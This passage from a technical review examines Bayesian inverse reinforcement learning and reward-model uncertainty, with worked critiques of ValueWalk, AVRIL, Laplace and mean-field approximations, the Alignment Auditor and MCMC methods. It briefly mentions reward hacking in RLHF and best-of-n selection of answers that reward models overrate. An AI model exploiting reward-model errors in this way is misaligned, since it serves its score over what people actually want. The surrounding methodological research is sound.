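With noise-free demonstrators, replacing the exact planner with a network lowers the score by about 9 points, and learning the biases does not recover any of this loss. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner does no better than the network that assumes optimal behaviour, which suggests that the low scores come from the assumption about noise. A wrong assumption about noise can thus lower scores far more than an approximate planner does. All these scores measure how useful a single inferred reward function is for the task, so they provide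 no evidence about the accuracy of a posterior.

### Avoiding the inner planning problem

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces ValueWalk, a method whose random walk moves through sets of Q-values instead of rewards. This avoids the planning needed to compute Q-values from rewards, because an action's reward is just its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. On the path to the café, the first muddy square has a reward of 3 − 4 = −1. ValueWalk uses the Q-values directly to compute the likelihood and converts them to rewards to compute the prior, with a determinant to correct for the change of variables.

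On the grid of 144 squares, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample. PolicyWalk took 18 seconds with the same gradient-based sampler, so much of the improvement over the original 246 seconds came from the sampler. Statistical tests on a grid of 9 squares checked posterior accuracy directly and found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors for any of the nine rewards. In three continuous control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk was compared with other methods only on how well the resulting policies scored and predicted unseen expert actions.

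Chan and van der Schaar save more computation with AVRIL, which learns a distribution over rewards but only one Q-function. A penalty term keeps the two roughly consistent. They acknowledge that a single Q-function cannot reflect a distribution of rewards. AVRIL did well in comparisons with imitation-learning methods, both on the control tasks and on intensive-care records, where the aim was to match doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics. As evidence about the posterior, Chan and van der Schaar show maps of its mean and spread on one gridworld, with no exact posterior for comparison.

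Bajgar and colleagues later supplied that comparison on 100 random gridworlds. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, against 89% for ValueWalk. Tying the rewards to one Q-function leaves out most of the uncertainty about what the best policy is. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, planning with AVRIL's average reward scored −22, against 75 for ValueWalk. AVRIL's good results on control tasks are compatible with this, because its policy there comes from the Q-function and not from the inferred rewards. (On the hospital data, Chan and van der Schaar did retrain a policy from the inferred rewards, and it performed almost as well as the original.)

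*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores candidate reward functions without Q-values, using examples from earlier tasks where both the behaviour and the reward function are known. For each candidate, the machine looks up examples from tasks with similar reward functions and measures how closely they resemble the observed state and action. This is a kernel density estimate, a smoothed count of nearby examples. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on reward functions that explain the behaviour as the number of examples grows without limit, provided the earlier reward functions cover the range of possibilities. Their simulated sepsis-treatment task used four earlier reward functions.

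They compared their method with the original Bayesian algorithm on a small grid and with AVRIL on larger problems. They measured how much reward was lost by acting on posterior samples and how tightly the posterior clustered around the true reward. Neither measure tests calibration, since an overconfident posterior also clusters tightly. The method also worked less well with many parameters. With 25 separate rewards on a 5 × 5 grid, the posterior mean was wrong in some squares.

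Mandyam and colleagues note that their density estimate is not normalised, which can introduce another bias. If squares on a grid are described by their coordinates, an example in a corner has fewer neighbouring squares to spread its weight over. With a Gaussian kernel one square wide, its total weight is about half that of an example in the middle, so reward functions that lead people into corners get too low a likelihood.

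### How far a wrong likelihood can move the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a small error in the likelihood can change the inferred reward. They study maximum likelihood, which reports only the best-fitting θ, and assume the data identify a single true θ. They measure the error in the likelihood by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true probability of the person's action to its modelled probability.

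Hong and colleagues describe an alarming worst case for continuous actions. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence, yet the squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible. They construct this person by adding spikes of probability at exactly the observed actions, but only under the true θ. The spikes are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, but because the assumed model lacks them, it can favour a θ far from the true one. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the spikes have to match the data set and make almost identical actions much less probable.

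They get a reassuring result if the log-likelihood is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence at the true θ

With unlimited data, a short argument shows why. Under the wrong model, the inferred θ fits the data at least as well as the true θ does. No model can fit better than the true probabilities, so the improvement is at most the divergence. Strong concavity means that moving a distance d away from the best fit costs at least cd²/2, which limits d² to 2/c times the divergence. (The printed proof averages one term over the wrong distribution, but this argument does not need that term.)

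Planning can break the concavity. In a counterexample by Hong and colleagues on a 3 × 3 grid, moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Their bound on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor can also be very loose. If the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the model's is 0.9, with five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 50, whereas a model that assigns equal probability to all five actions has a divergence of at most 1.6.

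The two-step planner's error in the café example is large by this measure. For a person who wants the café, its divergence is 1.1 at the start and 1.2 on the first muddy square, while predicting by coin toss would give at most 0.7.

Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in gridworlds and in a spacecraft-landing game, and found that small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. For evidence from real behaviour, they collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled data and treated it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred location of the landing pad shrank. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one unknown parameter and one sequence of models, and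 a truncated planner may differ from the true human in ways that sequence doesn't include.

Even a small error in θ can leave the true value far from the posterior's peak, relative to its width, when there are many observations. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows θ to be off by up to 0.14. If the posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n after n observed actions, it is also 0.14 at 50 actions, so the credible interval would probably still include the true θ. At 5,000 actions the standard deviation is 0.014, and the true θ may be ten standard deviations from the peak.

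## Summarising the posterior by a peak or a simple bell curve

A machine that can score every θ correctly still has to store the result. A program can tabulate a posterior over two weights, but a language model's reward function may have thousands, which is too many for any table. MCMC samples describe the posterior as accurately as computing time allows. Three summaries take less computation: the single most probable θ, a bell curve fitted at that peak (the Laplace approximation again, now applied to θ instead of to trajectories), and a bell curve that treats all the weights as independent (a mean-field approximation).

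### The most probable reward function

In the cup problem, a demonstration at 30 degrees leaves the exact belief in "horizontal" at 45%. "Vertical" is therefore the most probable hypothesis, and a robot that keeps only the peak will hold the cup upright. If the person wants it level, the robot loses 5 × π/2 = 7.9 points. Holding the cup level for someone who wants it upright loses only 1.6. Weighted by the two probabilities, the expected loss is 3.6 points for upright and 0.9 for level, so a robot that averages the two reward functions holds the cup level.

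The average works here because the value of any fixed plan is linear in the reward. The plan with the highest expected value under the posterior is therefore the best plan for the posterior mean reward.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless argue for using the peak, usually called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They object that the mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many under which the observed behaviour would be a mistake. The optimal behaviour under the averaged reward can therefore be behaviour that the expert never showed.

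Their example has five states in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert takes the first action everywhere, and the machine has to infer the two end rewards. The best policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state under bell-curve priors centred on the true values, and in the two leftmost states under a uniform prior. The best policy for the posterior peak is correct under both priors.

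The bell-curve version of this test favours the peak because Choi and Kim restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which cuts off much of each bell curve. The priors still peak at the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but their averages are now about 0.47 and 0.54. The uniform prior doesn't have this bias, so the objection has more force there. It is an objection to the likelihood, though. If the expert never errs, reward functions that make the expert's actions suboptimal should have zero probability, whereas the Boltzmann model gives them some. Someone who believes the expert is flawless should raise β, which would move the mean towards rewards that fit the behaviour.

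Choi and Kim also compared the peak and the mean on gridworlds. With the true prior, the peak lost less value than the mean in all four problems for which they report both, by margins from 0.09 to 2.05. The largest margin came from the problem with the fewest weights, so sampling error in the estimated mean may account for some of it. With a uniform prior, the peak led to better policies in three of the four problems, but its weights were further from the truth in all four (10.5 against 7.9 in the largest problem). The peak can therefore be good enough for choosing actions even though it is a worse guide than the mean to how much the person cares.

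Many methods find the peak of a posterior even though they aren't described as Bayesian. Choi and Kim prove this for several earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, including the maximum-entropy method. It is also true of language-model reward models trained on comparisons with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty acts as a bell-curve prior.

The peak has another defect, which more careful optimisation cannot fix: its position depends on how the designer writes the unknown. Suppose a reward has one weight θ, with a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The person makes five comparisons between options that differ by one unit of the feature, and picks the option with more of it every time. At β = 1, the posterior is proportional to

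σ(θ)⁵ × exp(−θ²/50), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

and σ(θ) is the probability of choosing the option with more of the feature. A designer could equally describe the person by the odds of that choice, exp(θ), or by its probability. All three descriptions contain the same information, and the table uses the same posterior for each:

| Quantity the machine treats as unknown | Most probable value, converted to odds |
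|---|---|
| The weight θ | 34 to 1 |
| The odds exp(θ) | 3.7 to 1 |
| The probability σ(θ) | 72 billion to 1 |

A density measures probability per unit, and changing from weights to odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others. This moves the peak, although the probability of any given range of preferences stays the same. The median stays at about 110 to 1 in all three cases. Only non-linear changes, such as taking logarithms, cause this problem, so multiplying a weight by a constant is harmless. The mean also depends on the choice of scale, but for planning it makes sense to average the reward itself, because plan values are linear in it, whereas there is no similar reason to prefer one scale for the peak.

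### A bell curve fitted at the peak

The Laplace approximation keeps the peak and adds a width. It measures how sharply the log-posterior curves at the peak and takes the inverse of that curvature as the variance. In the one-weight example, the slope is zero where 5σ(−θ) = θ/25, which gives θ = 3.54. The curvature there is 5σ(θ)σ(−θ) + 1/25 = 0.177, so the standard deviation is 2.37. Numerical integration gives the exact figures for comparison:

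| Quantity | Exact posterior | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 5.17 | 3.54 |
| Standard deviation | 2.86 | 2.37 |
| Probability that the preference is reversed (θ < 0) | 0.25% | 6.8% |
| Probability that θ exceeds 8.2 | 15% | 2.5% |
| Predicted chance of the same choice next time | 96% | 88% |

The exact posterior is lopsided. Five unanimous choices nearly rule out a negative weight, but they don't show whether the preference is strong or overwhelming, so only the prior limits high values of θ. Because a bell curve is symmetric, it puts too much probability on a reversed preference and too little on a very strong one, and it centres the estimate too low. Its prediction is also worse than the 97% given by the peak alone.

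More data usually removes this error. If the person makes 50 comparisons and chooses one way in 40 of them, the peak is at 1.38 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the exact mean is only about 0.04 higher. But the Laplace approximation is least accurate for values on which a person always chooses the same way. If all 50 choices agree, it gives a reversed preference a probability of 0.3%, whereas the exact probability is about 10⁻¹⁷.

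### Laplace approximations in language-model reward models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used a Laplace approximation to make reward models cautious. Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model produces many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. They trained a small reward model with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, and then fitted a bell curve over the added weights. This gives each answer a Gaussian reward centred on the ordinary model's score. They subtract from that score a penalty proportional to the Gaussian's variance or standard deviation.

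Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the winners with a larger reward model that stood in for human opinion. Without a penalty, the winners' scores began to fall when the number of answers became large. The penalty helped considerably. This is good evidence that the variance is larger for unfamiliar answers, but weak evidence that it has the right size, because they tried a range of multipliers for the penalty. If every variance were four times too large, a multiplier four times smaller would give exactly the same ranking.

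*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this family of methods with ensembles, which train several reward models and measure their disagreement, and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Its Laplace method freezes the language model and learns a single layer of weights on the features z that the model produces. With z⁺ for the preferred answer and z⁻ for the rejected one, the curvature matrix is

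H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where λ is the inverse of the prior variance and w = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), with Δ for the difference in reward. The factor w is large for close calls and small for easy ones. It changes whenever the estimate of θ changes, so a system that keeps collecting comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum. To save that work, *RewardUQ* follows an earlier method and leaves w out.

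This omission reverses the direction of the error. In the one-weight example, H becomes 5.04 instead of 0.177, and the standard deviation falls from 2.37 to 0.45. The probability of a reversed preference is about 10⁻¹⁵, far below the exact 0.25%, and the nominal 95% interval contains only 27% of the exact posterior. Since w never exceeds one quarter, dropping it makes the variance at least four times too small wherever the data outweigh the prior. The software then multiplies the widths by an adjustable factor, which can compensate on average but can't restore the difference between close comparisons and easy ones. The machine's uncertainty about a weight is therefore the same whether or not the comparisons were informative.

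In the experiments, the Laplace method ranked highest in most settings, though an ensemble beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and features from a model already tuned to predict preferences improved the results considerably. The ranking rewards correct predictions made with confidence and penalises incorrect ones, so it measures how useful the intervals are for choosing data. It does not compare the results with an exact posterior.

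Other recent work puts the approximation in different places:

- Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict a neural network's weights to 200 directions and update a bell curve over them after each comparison. On simulated control tasks, this took about a fifth of the time of an ensemble and less than a fortieth of the time of MCMC on the last layer. It predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than the alternatives.
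- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final layer's weights as random, and adds a second random variable for ambiguity in the preferences themselves.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior with a closed formula from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is in use.

Zhou and Biyik test calibration on one task with three random seeds. Their method had the smallest average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. They acknowledge that a single bell curve can't represent a group of people with conflicting preferences, because the posterior may then have several peaks.

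### Treating the weights as independent

A full bell curve over d weights needs a d × d table of variances and covariances. The mean-field version keeps only the d variances. This makes the table much smaller, but the discarded covariances show which combinations of weights the data leave uncertain.

Suppose that in every training comparison, the politer answer was also the longer one, by the same amount. The choices show how much the person values the two features together, but not how to divide that value between them. If the weight on politeness is higher than estimated, the weight on length must be lower, so the two weights are negatively correlated in the posterior. Take unit variances and a correlation of −0.9. The variance of the difference between the weights is then

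1 + 1 − 2 × (−0.9) = 3.8

and the variance of their sum is 0.2. The usual way to fit a mean-field approximation q to a posterior p is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. This heavily penalises q for putting probability where p has almost none. For a Gaussian posterior, each fitted variance equals the variance that weight would have if all the others were known, which here is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Adding two independent variances of 0.19 gives 0.38 for the difference.

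The machine therefore underestimates its uncertainty about the trade-off by a factor of ten in variance, or about three in standard deviation. If the estimated difference is 1 in favour of politeness, the exact probability that politeness matters more is 70%, but the mean-field figure is 95%. A nominal 95% mean-field interval for the difference would contain the true value only 46% of the time. The mean-field variance of the sum is also 0.38, which is too large because the exact value is 0.2.

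Unlike the Laplace error, the mean-field error grows with more data of the same kind. Comparisons in which both features change together carry no information about the difference between the weights, so its true variance stays at 3.8, the value set by the prior. Doubling the number of comparisons nevertheless lowers the mean-field estimate of that variance from 0.38 to about 0.20, which is 19 times too small. Only comparisons that separate the two features help, such as a short polite answer against a long rude one. A machine that chooses its own questions by looking for uncertainty is less likely to ask for these comparisons, because its approximate posterior shows little uncertainty about the difference.

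Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* and give the reward at each word its own Gaussian. They adapt AVRIL, whose intervals were far too narrow on gridworlds. For preference data, they derive a term log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected text, but train with −log p instead. This means the objective no longer approximates the posterior they started from. For example, a rejected sentence of 20 words, each with probability 0.1, has p = 10⁻²⁰, which makes the derived term practically zero and the substitute about 46.

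Their reward model predicted preferences better than a standard Bradley–Terry model. For example, its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 69.4%, on a helpfulness dataset with GPT-2 as the starting model. Fine-tuning uses only the expected reward, so neither this accuracy nor the win rates of the resulting models depend on whether the spread is right.

### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies a mean-field posterior to the more ambitious task of finding out what objective a language model has learned. The paper was published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, and a revised version includes larger models and another comparison of inference procedures.

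The experiment starts with a model trained to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Each comparison pairs this model's answer to a prompt with the untrained baseline's answer, and counts the trained model's answer as the winner. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, averaged over the text. The likelihood is Bradley–Terry, whose normaliser is easy to compute because it has only two terms. The pairs are split into five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

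The inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. Bou and colleagues then used the posterior mean as the reward to retrain the baseline model. With the reward from the first round, the new model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which are neither toxic nor useful. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real classifier.

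That is a demanding test of the posterior mean, which passes in the later rounds. It does not test the variances, because the training never uses them. The variances still detected outputs from prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted much better than a toxicity score did (0.86–0.88 against 0.55–0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an answer's reward and its distance from the training data. Much of this correlation comes from the formula. Under a mean-field posterior, the variance is a weighted sum of squared feature values, so it grows with distance from the average text even before training on any comparisons.

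### The fall from −196 to −897

Bou and colleagues use the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance as an audit measure. For a mean-field posterior, this is the sum of the log variances. A lower value means a smaller volume of plausible reward functions. They interpret a steady fall across the rounds as progress in resolving ambiguity, and any rise as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model.

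However, the uncertainty from a properly converged fit of this kind cannot rise as comparisons are added. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere when the reward is linear, so each new comparison increases the precision of the weights or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the answers contradict one another, so the uncertainty can fall steadily when labels are chosen by coin toss. In the one-weight example, five unanimous answers give a Laplace standard deviation of 2.37, while a split of three to two gives 0.90. The conflicting answers narrow the posterior more because they are good evidence that the preference is weak.

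Appendix E.3 compares inference in a single round with inference in five sequential rounds on Llama-3.2-1B:

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Ability to rank single texts by toxicity (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty about single texts that stems from θ | 0.127 | 0.068 |

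Under exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into rounds doesn't change the posterior, because multiplying the likelihoods gives the same result in any order. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space", but if both procedures used the same pairs, the gap of 701 measures computational error in at least one of them.

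Bou and colleagues do not state in the appendix which pairs the single round used. If it used one-fifth of them, ordinary learning could explain most of the gap. Assuming a prior variance of 1 and that Llama-3.2-1B's 2,048 internal features are equally informative, a fit that reaches −196 on one-fifth of the data would reach about −830 on all of it. But the single round is slightly more accurate than the final sequential result, which would be odd if it were just the first round, since they report that accuracy on pairs rises across the rounds.

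The number of optimisation steps does not appear to match either. The stated settings are 3,000 steps for a single fit and 3,000 for each of the five sequential rounds, or 15,000 in all. If 3,000 steps are too few for the variances to settle, the sequential procedure will look tighter simply because it ran longer.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve can make it too narrow, even with matched data and full convergence. If the machine in the one-weight example processes its five unanimous comparisons one at a time, with a new Laplace fit after each, it ends with a standard deviation of 1.85. Fitting all five together gives 2.37, and the exact posterior has 2.86. The early fits peak at weaker preferences, where the curvature is higher, and later rounds never revise the precision those fits added. The Auditor's fitting method averages the curvature over the bell curve instead of measuring it at the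 peak, but it also carries the precision forward. Its sequential posterior could therefore be both narrower and less accurate than one fitted to all the data at once. Shuffling the rounds would show how much the result depends on their order.

A fall of 701 in the log-determinant is also less dramatic than it sounds, because spread over 2,048 weights it reduces the typical standard deviation by 16%. The log-determinant scales with the number of weights, which makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. Bou and colleagues interpret the fall from −897 for the 1B model to −1,285 for the 8B model as better identification. But the 8B model has 4,096 weights, so its average is −0.31 per weight, against −0.44 for the 1B model. If the priors are the same, the 8B model's weights are less certain on average.

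The mean-field approximation also biases the log-determinant downwards. For a Gaussian posterior, the mean-field value is always at or below the true one. With the two correlated weights above, the true value is log 0.19, or −1.66, while the mean-field value is twice that, −3.32. Features inside a language model are often correlated, so the discrepancy across thousands of weights could be large.

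### Good calibration with a wrong posterior

Bou and colleagues support their posterior with evidence that its predictions are calibrated, meaning that choices given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. In the appendix, however, two posteriors have almost the same calibration error on pairs even though their log-determinants differ by 701, so calibration error is not enough to establish which of them, if either, has the right spread.

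In the politeness example, if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, the politer answer is again the longer one, and predictions depend almost entirely on the sum of the two weights. A posterior can therefore be badly overconfident about the difference between the weights and still predict every test pair well. The error matters when someone asks for a short polite answer, or when a model trained on the reward learns to raise its score through length alone.

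In the calibration figures, the reported Brier score of 0.053 is also too low for the reported accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A wrong prediction gives the actual outcome a probability of less than one half, so it contributes at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score can't be lower than 0.062, so the accuracy and the Brier score must come from different probabilities or different pairs. Bou and colleagues mention Platt scaling, which adjusts predicted probabilities after the fit to match observed frequencies. If every pair lists the trained model's answer first, this adjustment can achieve a low score by predicting "first" with high confidence for every pair. *RewardUQ* avoids this by including each pair in both orders.

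Ordinary MCMC could test the Auditor's variances directly. Because the reward is linear and the normaliser has only two terms, MCMC can sample the posterior over 2,048 weights without approximating the likelihood. Comparing those samples with the mean-field fit, using the same pairs and prior, would show for which trade-offs the Auditor understates the uncertainty.

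## Cancelling the normalising function by simulation

When people give demonstrations instead of comparisons, the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) remains in every step of the random walk. The exchange algorithm, which Murray and colleagues introduced in 2006, cancels this factor without computing Z(θ). It only requires simulating what a person with a given reward function would do.

### The exchange algorithm

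Suppose the walk stands at θ and the data consist of one demonstration ξ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Propose a nearby reward function θ′.
2. Simulate a person with reward function θ′, by drawing a trajectory w from P(w | θ′).
3. Compute the ratio a = [P(θ′) P(ξ | θ′) P(w | θ)] / [P(θ) P(ξ | θ) P(w | θ′)].
4. Move to θ′ with probability a, or with certainty if a is above one. Otherwise stay at θ.

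The numerator contains one likelihood under θ′ and one under θ, so it is divided by Z(θ′) × Z(θ). The denominator also contains one of each, so it is divided by the same product. Both cancel, which leaves

a = P(θ′)/P(θ) × exp(β[R(ξ, θ′) − R(ξ, θ)]) × exp(β[R(w, θ) − R(w, θ′)])

Every term in this expression is easy to compute. The name refers to swapping the data between θ and θ′. The ratio compares the current arrangement, in which θ explains the real demonstration and θ′ the simulated one, with the arrangement in which the two demonstrations are swapped.

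The last factor replaces Z(θ)/Z(θ′) and equals it on average over simulated trajectories, although a single value can be far off. Averaging over random trajectories also gave an unbiased estimate of Z(θ), but using that estimate still led to biased inference, so it is not obvious why a noisy estimate is acceptable here.

The reason is a balance between opposite moves. A random walk settles into the correct posterior if, for every pair of reward functions, it moves from θ to θ′ as often as it moves back. For moves that involve a particular simulated trajectory w, the frequency in one direction is proportional to

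P(θ) P(ξ | θ) P(w | θ′) × min(1, a) = min[P(θ) P(ξ | θ) P(w | θ′), P(θ′) P(ξ | θ′) P(w | θ)]

Swapping θ and θ′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The moves therefore balance for each w, and so overall. The noise makes individual steps less reliable but does not change how often the walk visits each value of θ in the long run.

In the cup problem, the formula for a proposed move from "horizontal" to "vertical" simplifies to a = exp(6β(s − w)), where s is the angle at which the person holds the cup and w is an angle simulated under "vertical". For a level cup at β = 1, this is exp(−6w). A typical simulated angle is 61 degrees, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.2%. Occasionally the simulated person holds the cup nearly level, and then the walk is likely to move. The average acceptance probability is 5.2%, exactly the value obtained from the two normalisers, so the walk is again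 on "horizontal" 95% of the time.

The exchange algorithm avoids computing the normaliser but rejects more proposals as a result. Murray and colleagues tested it on a problem with a known posterior, using proposals that a walk with the exact normaliser would always accept. The exchange algorithm rejected some of them. It did much better with small steps, because the last factor approaches one as θ′ approaches θ. They also describe bridging, a refinement that gradually modifies the simulated data to make them more plausible under θ. On a grid of 300 interacting binary variables, one bridging step improved performance enough to justify the extra computation, but using more steps did not.

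A harder requirement is that w must be an exact draw from the Boltzmann distribution. For the cup, a formula turns a uniform random number into an angle with the right distribution. For a robot arm with 70 numbers to choose, there is usually no such formula. Some models allow "perfect sampling", which runs a random walk designed to guarantee an exact draw. But Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, write that for most models of interest this is impossible or takes too much computation to be useful.

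### Double Metropolis–Hastings

Double Metropolis–Hastings (double MH) replaces the exact draw with the end point of a second random walk. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, this inner chain starts from one of the person's demonstrations. It repeatedly proposes a small change to the trajectory and accepts it with probability exp(β × change in reward under θ′), or with certainty if the reward increases. Z(θ′) cancels from the acceptance probability because it is the same for all trajectories under a fixed θ′. After a set number of steps, the current trajectory is used as w.

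If the inner chain is long enough, w is close to an exact draw, but if it is too short, w still resembles the demonstration it started from. With no steps, w equals ξ, the two exponential factors cancel, and a reduces to P(θ′)/P(θ). The walk then samples from the prior, as if the person had given no demonstration.

If the inner chain in the cup problem takes one random step of up to 10 degrees from a level cup, the machine's belief in "horizontal" is 55%. With no steps it would be 50%, and with an infinitely long chain it would be 95%. An inner chain that is too short therefore makes the machine learn too little from this demonstration. This error is less serious than the reversals caused by the other shortcuts, but a longer outer walk does not fix it.

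Some inner chains are too short even at the greatest length that is practical to run. Suppose a person guides an arm to the left of an obstacle, and small changes to the trajectory can't carry it through the obstacle to the right-hand side. Every simulated trajectory then also goes left, so the comparison never includes routes on the right, and the person's choice of side has no effect on the inferred values. Levine and Koltun's expansion around the demonstration also omits the routes on the right.

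The number of inner steps needed varies greatly between problems. Haran and colleagues tried several numbers of steps and judged the resulting samples with a curvature diagnostic. For an image model with 900 pixels in four colours, 80 inner updates were too few and 100 were enough. For a model of marriages among 16 Florentine families, three updates of a different kind were enough. For a questionnaire model with 78 parameters, the diagnostic was impractical, so they followed a rule of thumb from earlier work and ran ten updates for each of the 316 respondents.

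### Russian roulette

Pseudo-marginal MCMC is another exact algorithm. It runs a random walk using a positive, unbiased estimate of the likelihood at each θ, and the walk still converges to the correct posterior if it keeps each estimate until it moves. Such an estimate is hard to get here because the likelihood contains 1/Z(θ), and 1/Ẑ(θ) is too high on average even when Ẑ(θ) is unbiased.

Russian roulette estimators remove this bias by writing 1/Z as a series. For any constant C greater than Z/2,

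1/Z = (1/C) × [1 + (1 − Z/C) + (1 − Z/C)² + (1 − Z/C)³ + …]

Multiplying independent estimates of 1 − Z/C gives an unbiased estimate of each power. The series is infinite, so the algorithm randomly stops or continues after each term. It divides every term by the probability of reaching it, which keeps the average correct.

In the earlier example, Z = 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. With C = 2 and a coin toss after each term, the roulette estimate averages exactly 1, compared with 1.33 for the plain reciprocal, but has a standard deviation of 1. For 40 demonstrations, the likelihood contains 1/Z⁴⁰. A product of 40 roulette estimates has a standard deviation about a million times its mean, so nearly all such products are far too low and a few are enormous. A walk that reaches one of the enormous ones will stay there for a very long time.

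Running more simulations for each Ẑ reduces this spread, but every term in the series needs its own Ẑ. Haran and colleagues describe the method as exact in the long run but computationally demanding. When Ẑ exceeds C, the factor 1 − Ẑ/C is negative and can make the whole estimate negative. A larger C makes this less likely but slows the convergence of the series.

### Tests with simulated people

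Hoegerman and Losey brought double MH to reward learning and compared it with leaving out Z(θ), sampling alternatives and the max approximation. They simulated three robot tasks, each with two features:

- In Push, people traded off how far the robot pushed a box against how far the arm travelled.
- In Close, they traded off shutting a door against keeping the arm near the table.
- In Pour, they traded off keeping a cup upright against how far the arm travelled.

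For each task they simulated 100 people with randomly chosen θ, at β = 5 (noisy) and β = 25 (consistent). Each person gave three independent demonstrations drawn from the Boltzmann model. The error was the distance between the true θ and the mean of the robot's posterior.

Double MH had the lowest average error and leaving out Z(θ) the highest in every task and at both values of β. For Push at β = 5, Hoegerman and Losey report the following paired t-tests, which compare the methods' errors on the same simulated people:

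| Double MH compared with | t(99) | Average advantage, in standard deviations of the paired differences |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out Z(θ) | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Sampling alternatives | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| The max approximation | 3.7 | 0.37 |

The last column is t divided by √100. If the paired differences are normally distributed, double MH came closer to the truth than leaving out Z(θ) for about 78% of simulated people, than sampling for about 62%, and than the max approximation for about 64%. Its advantages over sampling and the max approximation, the two better approximations, are real but modest.

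The error in the posterior mean is a sensible measure here because, when people's θ come from the robot's prior, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior mean. A method with less error is therefore probably computing something closer to the exact mean. But we can learn little about the spread from this error.

The comparison with sampling also depends on how many alternatives the sampling robot averages over, which the paper does not give for these tasks. On the cup problem, double MH took 20% longer than sampling or the max approximation for the same number of outer steps. A fairer test would give each method the same computing time.

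### Tests with ten users

In the second experiment, ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks by physically correcting it. The tasks were pushing a box, pressing a button while avoiding an obstacle, and offering someone coffee before moving away. Each task had three or four features and three different values of θ. Before correcting the arm, participants watched it perform the ideal motion for the θ they were to teach.

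Hoegerman and Losey analysed the corrections in two ways. The independent version treats each correction as a separate choice. The dependent version treats the whole sequence as one choice, since a person often uses the next push to fix what went wrong with the last. It had lower error overall, with F(1, 29) = 10.1. (The paper gives p < .001, but this F value corresponds to p ≈ .0035, which is still significant.)

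In the dependent version, double MH had lower error than each of the other three methods, and also lower regret (both p < .001). Regret is the reward lost by the learned trajectory, judged by the θ that participants had been asked to teach. It matters because an error in θ is harmless if the robot still does the right thing.

These are the paper's only results from people who did not behave exactly as the Boltzmann formula prescribes, so they are valuable evidence that the method can work despite some misspecification. But all ten participants came from one university community, and eight had interacted with robots before. The analysis also has 29 degrees of freedom, so it appears to have treated ten people on three tasks as 30 independent cases, although results from the same person are not independent.

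Showing participants the ideal motion also made the problem easier than learning someone's own values, because it gave them a definite trajectory to reproduce. Someone correcting a robot at home may have no exact trajectory in mind, and their preferences may not fit three or four features. The study doesn't show how double MH would compare with the other methods under those conditions.

### One simulated trajectory used K times

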